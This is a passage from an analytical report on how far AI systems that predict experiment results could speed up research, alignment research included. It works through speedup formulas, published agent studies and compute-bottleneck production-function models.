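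No large published test appears to measure how well AI models predict how much a method will reduce the alignment failure it is meant to fix. Such a prediction would have helped the honesty project at the start of this report. There also seem to be no large tests for interpretability, reinforcement learning on alignment goals, or systems that monitor other AI systems. For yes-or-no questions about fine-tuning, a reasonable guess is that a predictor trained on similar experiments would be right 65–75% of the time, and a leading model without such training only slightly more often than chance. For most other alignment experiments, there isn't enough evidence for even a rough figure.

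Researchers could fill part of this gap with fairly little effort. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers left a written description and a score for each method they trained. Those records could be used to test whether a model can predict the size of an improvement, and whether its confidence shows which runs a team could safely skip.

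## How much experimentation does an imperfect predictor save?

Researchers can use an imperfect predictor to replace experiments, accepting the predicted results without running them, or to rank candidate experiments and run only the few with the best predicted results. Replacement needs more accuracy, because a wrong prediction stands unless someone checks it. A predictor only somewhat better than chance can still be useful for ranking, because researchers run the top-ranked experiments and see the real results.

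### Replacing runs

Suppose experiments take a share $p$ of a project's time, and predictions could replace a fraction $c$ of that experimental work, which is the coverage. A careful team would still run a fraction $v$ of the covered experiments to check the predictor, so it saves $pc(1-v)$ of the original time. Getting the predictions adds an overhead $o$, also measured as a fraction of the original project. The speedup is then

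$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{1 - pc(1-v) + o}.$$

With $p = 0.5$, $c = 0.6$, $v = 0.25$ and no overhead, the team saves $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.75 = 0.225$ of the project's time. Its speedup is $1/0.775$, or 1.29, well below the ceiling of 2. The saving is proportional to $c(1 - v)$, so checking a quarter of the predictions reduces it as much as lowering the coverage from 60% to 45%.

Most of the systems below read finished code, so for them $p$ is the run share, not the larger build-and-run share.

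This formula treats every prediction as correct, but some errors are harder to catch than others. If the predictor wrongly predicts that an idea will work, the team will probably run it anyway, to get the trained model or confirm the score, and will find the mistake. But the team drops ideas that are predicted to fail, so it never learns which of them would have worked.

Suppose the predictor rejects 20% of the good ideas. If the team checks a random quarter of the predictions, it recovers a quarter of those ideas and still loses 15% of all its good ideas. To end up with as many good ideas as before, it has to work through about 1.18 times as many ideas ($1/0.85$), which reduces the speedup from 1.29 to about 1.10. A team that lost more than 22.5% of its good ideas would be slower with the predictor than without it.

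The table adds these losses one at a time for a project in which experiments take up half the time. The 3% overhead is close to what one AI research agent, described below, spent comparing candidates.

| Assumption added | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Predictions replace every experiment | 2.00 |
| Predictions cover only 60% of experimental work | 1.43 |
| The team checks a quarter of the predictions | 1.29 |
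| Predictions take 3% of the original project's time | 1.24 |
| The team loses 15% of its good ideas | 1.06 |

The last row is too pessimistic for a team that needs only one working method and has several good candidates, because losing one of them does little harm. The row fits better when each good idea adds to the final result.

### A measured case of replacement

In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much running time an AI agent can save by predicting the output of some programs instead of running them. Their agent writes programs for 17 past machine-learning competitions. They trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model to read a program and predict everything it would print, including error messages, the training log and the final validation score. At each step, the agent considers four candidate programs and uses the predictions to choose one. It accepts the predicted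 output for that program if the model is confident, and otherwise runs the program.

The researchers set the confidence thresholds according to how long a run takes. A faulty program usually crashes within seconds, so the agent can run many of those and see the real error message. A working program trains to the end, and these runs take up most of the time, so the agent can skip them at lower confidence. The agent always runs a program that the model expects to set a new best score, because the final submission must be based on a real result.

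Skipping runs in this way reduced real execution time by 30–40%, depending on how the agent chose between candidates. The solutions didn't clearly get worse. The agent's average percentile rank among human contestants changed by between −0.9 and +4.7 points, and most of these changes were within the margin of error.

Substituting a 30–40% cut for $c(1-v)$ in the formula gives a speedup of 1.18 to 1.25 if runs take half of a project's time, and 1.06 to 1.09 if they take a fifth.

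Ko and colleagues also compared their confidence rule with skipping runs at random. With one method of choosing candidates, the confidence rule needed 19% less real execution than random skipping to reach a similar standing. A team with a well-calibrated predictor should therefore mostly check low-confidence predictions, plus a few chosen at random.

These savings depended on training data from past runs of 497,056 programs, all written for the same 17 competitions. The predicted output matched the real output 77.9% of the time on new programs for those competitions, and 53.3% of the time on three competitions left out of training. Even the lower figure was better than that of much larger models without this training. Few alignment teams can have anywhere near that many records of closely related experiments.

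More than half of the training programs had crashed, so the model spent a lot of its learning on how to spot bugs. Spotting bugs would save time in alignment research too, but a researcher can't learn whether an idea is good from a prediction that its code will crash.

One method in the study tries to protect good ideas that the model underrates. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each candidate's predicted gain:

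$$\text{priority} = \text{predicted gain} + \beta \times \text{uncertainty}.$$

Suppose program A has a predicted gain of 5% and an uncertainty of 0.1, and program B has a predicted gain of 3% and an uncertainty of 0.3. The agent adds a bonus of $\beta$ times the uncertainty to each predicted gain. With $\beta = 0.5$, A scores $0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10$ and B scores $0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18$, so the agent picks B. The uncertainty here is the model's probability that the program won't finish cleanly. The model's score predictions get less accurate as this probability rises, though it is a slightly odd thing to reward. In a test that changed only the bonus, agents with it reached the 45th percentile on average, and agents without it reached the 39th.

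### Ranking candidates

If a good ranking lets a team reach the same result with $k$ times fewer runs, Amdahl's law applies in its original form, with $k$ now standing for runs avoided rather than for faster runs:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}.$$

Suppose that one idea in ten works, so a team that runs everything needs ten runs per success. Out of 100 ideas, a predictor that classifies 80% of good ideas and 80% of bad ones correctly would keep 8 of the 10 good ones and 18 of the 90 bad ones. The team then needs 26 runs for 8 successes, or 3.25 runs per success, so $k$ is about 3.1 (10/3.25). With $p = 0.5$, the formula gives a speedup of 1.51.

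But the team also threw away two good ideas, so it has to think of 12.5 ideas per success instead of 10. If the rest of its work grows in proportion, the speedup is only 1.27. With $p = 0.2$ it is 0.94, so the team would have been better off running everything. Filtering helps when ideas are quick to produce and experiments are slow to run. This is often true for AI agents, which can draft many ideas in the time one run takes. A researcher who has spent a week designing an experiment has much more reason to run it, even if the prediction is unfavorable.

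*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest saving so far. It first tests how well language models choose the better of two programs, using 18,438 pairs that AI agents had written for 26 machine-learning tasks. Each model saw both programs and a short report on the data, which might include a warning, for example that only 8.5% of the cases are positive. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose correctly 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%. Always choosing the more complicated program was correct 50.8% of the time.

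An accuracy of 61.5% is more useful than it sounds, because running the programs is also an imperfect guide. Agents judge a program by its score on validation data, and the program with the higher validation score did better on the hidden test data in only 72.2% of pairs. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the best model improved on guessing by about half as much as running both programs would have, and it took seconds instead of hours. It did worse with longer lists, picking the best of five programs 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

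Zheng and colleagues then built a predictor into an agent. At each improvement step the agent drafts ten candidates, compares them in pairs, and runs only the winner. It acts on a comparison only when the model's stated confidence is at least 0.7. The agent converged six times faster than a standard agent that learns only from real runs, and explored 3.2 times as many programs. On average it beat 73.9% of human contestants, compared with 69.5% for the standard agent.

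The prediction step may have helped partly by screening out programs that score well on validation data for bad reasons. Only 30% of the standard agent's intended improvements raised the hidden test score, compared with 53% of the predicting agent's.

Putting $k = 6$ into the formula gives a speedup of 1.71 when runs take half of a project's time and 1.20 when they take a fifth. These speedups are most of the way to the ceilings of 2 and 1.25, so if a sixfold saving were typical, better predictors would add little.

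However, the sixfold figure comes from only five tasks with three runs each. On two of the tasks, both agents beat 99% or more of the human contestants, which left no room for a difference in final quality. On a third, the predicting agent did slightly worse. About four fifths of the total improvement came from a single task, recognising cacti in aerial photographs.

*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger test that found a much smaller saving. An agent had ten runs on each of 20 tasks taken from published machine-learning papers, with 24 hours on one H200 processor for each run. At every step it generated 15 candidates, and a language model compared them in a knockout tournament, using the code and the scores of programs the agent had already run. The agent with the tournament needed 14.9 hours to reach the average score that an agent choosing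 at random reached in 24, so $k$ is about 1.6, which gives a speedup of 1.23 at $p = 0.5$ and 1.08 at $p = 0.2$. This result is fairly uncertain. On a randomly chosen task, a guided run beat an unguided one about 59% of the time, and the 95% interval began at 51%.

The 14.9 hours exclude the time the model spent comparing candidates. The comparisons took 0.66 hours per 24-hour run, which is the 3% overhead used earlier. Accounting for that time made little difference to the final score.

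Foster and colleagues also estimated how much perfect choices would raise the score. They built an agent that ran all 15 candidates at every step and kept the one with the best validation score, but counted only the winner's running time. Its final score was 0.748, compared with 0.684 for random choice and 0.711 for the language model's tournament, on a scale where 1 equals the best published result. The tournament therefore gained about 40% as much over random choice as perfect one-step choices did.

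In a second version, the agent could test candidates in five-minute pilot experiments before choosing, for example by training for less time or on part of the data. This raised the final score to 0.729, or about 70% of the possible gain. In a separate test on pairs of past programs, models choosing without pilots were right 65–67% of the time, while an agent with five-minute pilots was right 79% of the time. Four hours of pilots raised this only to 84%. But the pilots took time, so the agent reached the random agent's final score no sooner than it did with the tournament alone. For an alignment team, a quick run on a small model may complement prediction better than a full run or no run.

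| Study | Measured saving | Speedup at $p = 0.2$ | Speedup at $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues | 30–40% less running time ($k$ = 1.4–1.7) | 1.06–1.09 | 1.18–1.25 |
| Foster and colleagues | $k$ = 1.6 | 1.08 | 1.23 |
| Zheng and colleagues | $k$ = 6 | 1.20 | 1.71 |

The two larger studies agree fairly well although they used predictions differently, so a $k$ of about 1.5 seems a safer assumption for current systems than 6. Even 1.5 may be too high for human researchers. As Bansal and colleagues point out, most research agents decide which ideas to keep by running every candidate, so a predictor can eliminate many wasted runs. Human researchers already discard many ideas after thinking about them for a few minutes. A predictor saves them runs only where it is more accurate than they are, or where it can assess more candidates than they have time to consider.

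### Predictors need past experiments

Predictions improve much more when the model can consult records of earlier experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* provides the best evidence for this, using 2,653 experiment records that took 171,862 hours on H100 processors to produce. The records come from nine research environments, each with its own starting model, training setup and measure of success. Six cover pre-training, two cover post-training and one covers running models efficiently. Claude Opus 5 predicted how much a proposed change would improve the result, either with no records or with a collection of past changes and their measured effects.

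In one test, the model chose 3 of 16 candidates to run. Its regret was the difference between the best candidate in the pool and the best of the three it chose. Records from the same environment reduced regret by 58% on average. In a similar test on pre-training, records from other environments reduced it by 52%.

The practical size of this benefit varies. In one pre-training environment, a random choice had an average regret of 0.0132 bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The predictor's choices had a regret of 0.0028 without records and 0.0007 with them. The improvement from records was smaller than the standard deviation of 0.0054 between training runs that differed only in their random seed, so most of the useful gain came from the predictor's prior knowledge. Records mattered more in an environment that used reinforcement learning to improve a model's coding. Regret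 there was 4.2 percentage points for a random choice, 2.2 for the predictor alone, and 0.8 for the predictor with records of only 34 past experiments.

The researchers then simulated a longer project with eight rounds. Each round introduced 16 new candidates and allowed three runs, for a total of 24 runs. The 15.8% gain reported earlier for records from the same environment came from this simulation. The gain is a better result from the same number of runs, so it can't go into the ranking formula as a $k$. A team could save time instead by stopping once it matched the result it would otherwise have reached, but the saving would depend on how quickly results improve from round to round.

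Giving models records of past experiments improved their predictions more than using a better model or longer reasoning did. Across 13 language models, the rank correlation between predicted and real results ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the worst model with records did slightly better than the best one without. Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest improved its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it records at the lowest setting improved it to 0.89.

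A predictor that relies on records of earlier experiments is less of a substitute for experiments than it first appears. In the eight-round simulation, the model consulted 244 records. At that environment's average of about 18 H100-hours per experiment, producing them took about 4,400 H100-hours, ten times as much as the 24 runs they helped to choose. Using the records saves compute overall only if they already exist or if researchers use them for many later decisions. Scoring 16 candidates with the predictor cost only about $6, or 5% of the price of a typical experiment.

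Records from other environments can also mislead a predictor. One proposed change involved a variant of Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training. Similar changes had usually helped elsewhere, so a simple statistical method that copies the results of the most similar records predicted an improvement. But the target environment already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse. Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly without seeing any records. Alignment researchers would face the same problem if a kind of honesty training had helped several models and they wanted to apply it to one that had already received it.

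A field that wanted a good predictor would also have to record its failed experiments, which published papers mostly leave out.

### Experimental judgement as a whole

*TasteVal* measures a broader skill that includes prediction. An AI model works as the researcher on eight problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. It decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, but doesn't write the code. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, runs the experiments on a single H100 and reports the results. Each run may use up to 40 hours of processor time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions with the same coding agent, at least two on each problem. The best human attempt on each problem became the baseline.

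The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best expert needed 40 processor-hours to reach a certain score and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier on that problem is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, at 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results differed greatly from problem to problem. If $k = 2.3$ in the ranking formula, the speedup is 1.39 at $p = 0.5$ (1.07 to 1.63 across the interval) and 1.13 at $p = 0.2$.

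The multiplier covers everything the researcher does, from thinking of ideas and designing tests to interpreting results, cancelling bad runs and choosing which version to submit, so this speedup can't be credited to prediction. It also compares a model working alone against an expert who had no AI help in designing experiments, so it doesn't show how much a predictor would help that expert.

Some evidence suggests that prediction helps. In one variation, the researchers kept Opus 5 from idling while experiments ran and made it generate much more reasoning. It then often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing results, and listed the conditions under which it would abandon an experiment. Its compute efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, although the interval ran from a 14% fall to a 118% rise. The model also searched the literature more widely, which may explain any improvement.

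The multiplier may be lower in much alignment research, where people often disagree about how to measure success. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The lower figure exaggerates Opus 5's disadvantage against the human experts, who had been able to see their scores. Still, the drop suggests that experimental judgement is worth less when nobody can say exactly what a good result is, and the same is probably true of predictions.

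The study also tested prediction on its own, using 1,173 completed experiments from the main runs on four of the problems. Models were given the description of each experiment, along with the earlier experiments in the same run and their scores, and had to predict the new score. A team would use a predictor in much the same way, giving it their recent results and consulting it before writing any code.

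The researchers divided each error by the typical change in score from one experiment to the next in that run. Predicting that each score would match the last one gave an average error of 0.61. The researchers also repeated 24 of the experiments nine times each to measure random variation between repeats, and estimated that even a perfect predictor would have an average error of about 0.21.

Models have closed about half of the gap between these two figures, which puts their error at about 0.41. Suppose a team's score typically moves by 2 points between experiments. Predicting that the last score will repeat would miss by about 1.2 points on average, a current model by 0.8, and a perfect predictor by 0.4. With an error of 0.8 points, a model can pick out an experiment that will raise the score by 5 points, but it can't reliably choose between two that will raise it by 1 and 1.5. The models'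 progress looks slightly smaller against a better baseline. Predicting that the new score will equal the best so far gives an error of 0.56 rather than the models' 0.41, so they have closed only a little over 40% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect predictor.

Prediction seems to be improving much more slowly than experimental judgement as a whole. The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while prediction error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in 2024. Small improvements in prediction could have large effects on the choice of experiments, but most of the recent rise in the multiplier probably came from other skills. If prediction error keeps falling at the same rate, models will have closed 90% of the gap by about October 2030, with an interval from October 2029 to December 2031.

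## What ceilings do compute-bottleneck models imply?

To forecast how fast AI research would go if AI systems did most of it, economists use a formula that, unlike Amdahl's law, lets more of one input partly make up for less of another. They mainly want to know whether a shortage of compute would hold back an almost unlimited supply of AI researchers. The same formula also works for the opposite question of how much faster a fixed number of researchers would work if experiment results required no compute.

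### The production function

A production function gives the output that a set of inputs can produce. The one in these forecasts is

$$Y = [aK^r + (1-a)L^r]^{1/r}.$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of research progress, $K$ is experiment compute, and $L$ is research labour by people or AI systems. Both inputs equal 1 at today's level, so $Y$ is also 1, and $K = 10$ means ten times today's compute. The weight $a$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the work currently depends on compute. If $a = 0.3$, then 1% more compute raises the pace by about 0.3%, and 1% more labour raises it by about 0.7%.

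The exponent $r$ controls how easily one input can make up for the other. At $r = 1$ the inputs are interchangeable, and the formula is a weighted average. As $r$ falls, substituting one for the other gets harder, and when $r$ is very negative, the pace depends almost entirely on whichever input is scarcer.

Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-r)$, instead of $r$. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by about $\sigma$ percent. At $\sigma = 0$, it keeps the same number of processors per researcher whatever the processors cost. At $\sigma = 1$, where $r = 0$, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, $K^aL^{1-a}$. Increasing one input while the other stays fixed runs into a ceiling on output only if $r$ is negative, which means $\sigma$ is below 1.

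Setting $r = -1$ gives Amdahl's law exactly. If a tool makes compute go $k$ times as far and labour stays at 1, then

$$Y = [ak^{-1} + (1-a)]^{-1} = \frac{1}{(1-a) + a/k},$$

which is the earlier formula with $a$ in place of $p$. This happens because, at $r = -1$, the time needed for one unit of research is $a/K + (1-a)/L$, the sum of a compute stage and a labour stage that never overlap.

### Unlimited labour and unlimited results

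Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, sets out the usual argument before criticising it. The explosion in the title is AI progress that keeps accelerating as AI systems improve their own software, without any more hardware. Suppose $K$ stays at 1 while $L$ grows without limit. If $r$ is negative, $L^r$ shrinks to zero and the pace approaches

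$$a^{1/r}.$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $r = -0.4$, the limit is about 5.7, so even trillions of superintelligent researchers would make progress less than six times as fast as today. Epoch AI had used a value of $r$ near $-0.4$, from a study of American manufacturing, to argue that an intelligence explosion would soon end.

A predictor reverses the roles. If it supplies every experiment result for free, it acts like unlimited effective compute in the hands of a fixed number of researchers. Now $K^r$ shrinks to zero, and the ceiling is

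$$(1-a)^{1/r}.$$

| $r$ | Elasticity | Free results, $a = 0.5$ | Free results, $a = 0.3$ | Unlimited labour, $a = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.13 | 1.49 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.43 | 3.33 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 20 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 5.9 | 412 |

For a given $r$, the predictor's ceiling falls as $a$ falls. The forecast described earlier scored alignment as less limited by compute than capabilities research. Although that makes adding thousands of AI researchers more useful for alignment, it makes adding only a predictor less useful, because getting experiment results without compute helps less when researchers weren't short of experiments.

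This result depends on holding $r$ fixed, but alignment research may also have a different $r$. If its researchers can more easily replace experiments with thinking, the ceiling could be higher despite the lower $a$. The table gives a ceiling of 5.9 for $a = 0.3$ and $r = -0.2$, but only 2 for $a = 0.5$ and $r = -1$.

The weight $a$ also depends on how much compute a team already has. In a field with $a = 0.3$ and $r = -1$, a typical group would work 1.43 times as fast as it does now if experiment results took no compute. A group with half the usual compute per researcher would work 1.86 times as fast. University groups that can't afford many processors might therefore gain more than the average for their field.

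*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under the model's assumptions, a company that minimises its costs spends a share $a$ of its research budget on compute. Budgets can therefore be used to measure $a$, but only if the company is free to trade researchers for processors. A safety team that receives a fixed compute allocation and is refused more could have a small compute budget and a high $a$.

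The analogy between a predictor and compute is also incomplete, because an early prediction can save the work of coding an experiment, which the production function counts as labour. For interpretability, where experiments need little compute but a lot of code, this saving could matter more than the value of $a$.

### How easily can thinking replace compute?

Davidson reports that economists' estimates of $r$ for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, and argues that the value for AI research is probably closer to zero. The estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful, which fast-thinking AI researchers might do in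 days.

He also argues that the estimates describe more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. This argument doesn't apply to a predictor used by the same human researchers, because they would have more results but be no better at thinking of good questions.

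Davidson also argues that the scarce input is experiments rather than compute, and that more efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same processors. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and efficiency doesn't increase the number of those. Davidson answers that the largest runs have grown faster than the supply of compute over the past ten years, so the number of experiments near that size has fallen, yet algorithms kept improving.

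Davidson's argument from plausibility may be the most important one here. With $a = 0.5$, any $r$ below about −0.3 means that unlimited labour could never make progress ten times as fast. Davidson finds this implausible because abundant labour could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale and stop them early. He concludes that $r$ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

Applied to predictions, the same test suggests the opposite. With $a = 0.5$ and $r = -0.2$, free results would make human researchers 32 times as fast. But the highest ceiling estimated earlier for a fixed project was only 4, for post-training. Being able to choose better experiments would raise that ceiling, but probably not eightfold. A lower $a$ can reconcile the two intuitions. With $a = 0.3$ and $r = -0.5$, the ceiling is 11 with unlimited labour, which Davidson might accept, and only 2 with free results.

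Davidson mentions an extreme case in which thinking replaces compute entirely: a huge number of AI systems could simulate an experiment by working through the neural network's arithmetic in their heads. He says this isn't feasible in practice. A predictor is meant to provide much of the benefit with a tiny fraction of the computation, by estimating the result instead of calculating it.

He is fairly unsure of his conclusion. He gives a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, better software could within a year have the same effect as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

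### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity directly. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If the companies minimise costs, then

$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{research compute}}{\text{staff}}\right) = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\left(\frac{\text{wage}}{\text{price of compute}}\right).$$

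Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over this period, and compute per employee rose even faster than the price ratio. The estimated elasticity was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.6. At that value, there would be no ceiling on the gain from more labour or from free results.

They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's main models. Chips got cheaper, but the largest models grew so much that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. An elasticity can't be negative, so they treat this as roughly zero. At zero, labour and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions. A company that already has the right balance would gain nothing from extra researchers alone or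 from experiment results that need no compute alone.

So the two specifications cover nearly the whole range of possible answers. Which one suits alignment research better may depend on the project. Raw compute seems the more sensible measure for the honesty and sycophancy experiments described earlier, which used fairly small models. Studying failures that appear only in the most capable models would require near-frontier experiments.

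The data also have serious weaknesses. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The constant number of experiments in the near-frontier version is therefore an assumption, not a measurement. The staff figures include people who work on products and operations.

They say their robustness checks gave similar results, which is mostly right. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, the first elasticity estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89. With $a = 0.5$, this would mean a ceiling of about 325 instead of none, although the data can't reliably distinguish 0.89 from 1.

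Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive and say that nobody knows what the function looks like. They suggest that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the teams' progress. An easier option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would probably reveal more about $a$ than about $r$. With $a = 0.5$, doubling the compute raises the pace by 33% if $r = -1$ and by 40% if $r = -0.2$. Few managers could tell a 33% increase from a 40% one, even though the ceilings are 2 and 32 respectively. Asking about a hundredfold increase in compute would separate the two cases better, but managers have no experience with increases that large.

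Other forecasters assume an answer. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experiment compute as the only input to better algorithms, which amounts to $a = 1$, so the speedup from a perfect predictor would have no ceiling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experiment compute out of its model but acknowledges that it could be a bottleneck.

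### Intuitions about slow and fast companies

The five AI company researchers in Forethought's interviews considered a company that replaces each employee with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This would multiply labour by 900, while compute kept growing at its usual rate. They thought overall progress might become 2 to 20 times as fast, but stressed that they were very uncertain.

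With $a = 0.5$, a speedup of 2 corresponds to an $r$ of about −1, which gives a ceiling of 2 for a perfect predictor. A speedup of 20 corresponds to an $r$ of about −0.07, which gives a ceiling of about 20,000. We can therefore learn very little from the interviews about how much a perfect predictor could help, even if all five researchers were right about the effect of more labour.

Their comments on choosing experiments are more useful. One researcher thought that many people are already good at this, that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get, and that past experiments give little guidance about what to try next. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so a better way of choosing might find many more of them. In the previous section, records of past experiments helped predictors a lot, which counts against the first researcher's claim about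 past experiments, at least for choices among similar candidates.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* instead compares three imaginary companies, each with 10 million H100-years of compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Typical of a leading AI company | Among the world's 100 best |
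| H100 processors | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is an imagined company with a very large number of AI researchers that think 50 times as fast as people. SlowCorp is NormalCorp with much less labour, and the essay's guess is that NormalCorp would progress at least ten times as fast as SlowCorp. If losing that much labour slows progress so much, gaining a similar amount should speed it up a lot, so AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. The essay's best guess is 20 times.

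SlowCorp is also a fairly good model of researchers with a predictor, because it has about 250 times as much compute per week of researcher time as NormalCorp. In the production function, multiplying both inputs by 250 multiplies output by 250. Scaling SlowCorp up this way gives it roughly NormalCorp's labour and 250 times NormalCorp's compute. If SlowCorp achieves a tenth of what NormalCorp does, the enlarged company achieves 25 times as much as NormalCorp. If SlowCorp achieves a hundredth, the enlarged company achieves 2.5 times as much. Someone who expects SlowCorp to get almost nothing done should therefore expect little from prediction alone. These figures are generous, because real research teams that grow 250-fold rarely produce 250 times as much.

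A critic in the comments objected that SlowCorp would do badly for the wrong reason, because current methods weren't designed for 625,000 processors per researcher. An ordinary large training run doesn't fit into a week. If AI research had always had so much compute and so little labour, companies would have automated far more of the search over training settings. This objection seems right, and it applies to predictors too. A team that could suddenly predict results without running experiments would at first have no good way to use most of the predictions, so its early gains might be much smaller than its later ones.

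The essay also acknowledges that the fall to SlowCorp could be much larger than the rise to AutomatedCorp. A wheat farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows very little, but a hundred times the usual water barely helps, and the same could be true of AI companies if they have similarly balanced their spending on labour and compute. The essay argues that this is unlikely because the compute available for research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012 without either input becoming useless. Another commenter replied that the number of near-frontier experiments had not grown in this way. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on the same point.

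One commenter guessed that researchers gain little from thinking longer between experiments. That would weaken the case for AutomatedCorp but strengthen the case for a predictor, because researchers would need the next result before more thinking helped much.

### How much $r$ matters for an imperfect predictor

Much of this uncertainty matters little unless the predictor is close to perfect. The table shows the speedup with $a = 0.5$ when predictions make experiment compute $k$ times as effective.

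| $r$ | $k = 1.5$ | $k = 2.5$ | $k = 10$ | $k = 100$ | Free results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.16 | 1.23 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| −1 | 1.20 | 1.43 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 1.21 | 1.52 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 1.22 | 1.55 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |

At $k = 1.5$, the value suggested earlier for current systems, all four speedups are between 1.16 and 1.22. A predictor that is always right but covers 60% of experimental work leaves 40% to run, so the same compute goes 2.5 times as far. The speedup is then 1.43 under Amdahl's law and 1.55 with $r = -0.2$, although their ceilings are 2 and 32. To reach a speedup of 16, half the higher ceiling, compute would have to go about 14,000 times as far, so predictions would have to replace more than 99.99% of experimental work.

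Removing the ceiling altogether changes little at this scale. In an analysis of coding at Anthropic, Kwa (2026) cites a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of AI research is roughly labour$^{0.55}$ × compute$^{0.45}$. This is the Cobb-Douglas case, which sets no limit on the speed-up from getting results without using compute. Even so, a predictor would have to make each unit of compute 4.7 times as productive to double the pace.

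A predictor might exceed these ceilings if its effect isn't equivalent to adding compute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) has a separate term for research taste, the ability to choose research directions, pick experiments and learn from them. Taste multiplies the combined output of labour and compute. If better predictions make the labour and compute used in each experiment 1.5 times as productive, the pace of research rises by a factor of 1.5 whatever $r$ is. This model fits a predictor that helps researchers decide what to build, because a bad experiment wastes coding time as well as processor time. It fits less well when the predictor sorts through finished programs, or when much of the labour goes into work that the choice of experiment doesn't affect. TasteVal's compute multiplier can't show which model is right, because it measures only the compute saved.

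### Moving time to other work

So far, labour has stayed fixed while results became cheaper. But researchers who spend less time on experiments can spend more time on everything else. Kwa applies the same kind of production function to a researcher's hours, with coding as one input and all other work as the other. Let $\beta$ be the share of time that coding took before AI, $g$ the factor by which coding gets faster, and $\sigma$ the elasticity between coding and other work. If researchers divide their time in the best possible way, their output grows by a factor of

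$$U = [\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)]^{1/(\sigma-1)}.$$

When $\sigma$ is below 1 and coding takes no time at all, this approaches $(1-\beta)^{1/(\sigma-1)}$. At $\sigma = 0$ the limit is $1/(1-\beta)$, which is Amdahl's ceiling. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the limit is $1/(1-\beta)^2$, so a researcher who used to spend half their time coding could become 4 times as productive, compared with twice at $\sigma = 0$. One factor of 2 comes from unlimited code, and the other comes from having twice as many hours for the remaining work. In the function for compute and labour, an elasticity of 0.5 gave only Amdahl's ceiling, because nobody can convert spare compute into human labour.

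Kwa then uses data from Anthropic to estimate $\sigma$. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding and other work were useful only in fixed proportions, and coding had taken half of researchers' time, code output could at most have doubled. $\sigma$ could be below 0.5 only if AI had made coding more than 23 times as fast and researchers now spent less than 17% of their time on it. Kwa finds this implausible and concludes that $\sigma$ is at least 0.5. Others at METR disagree with the analysis.

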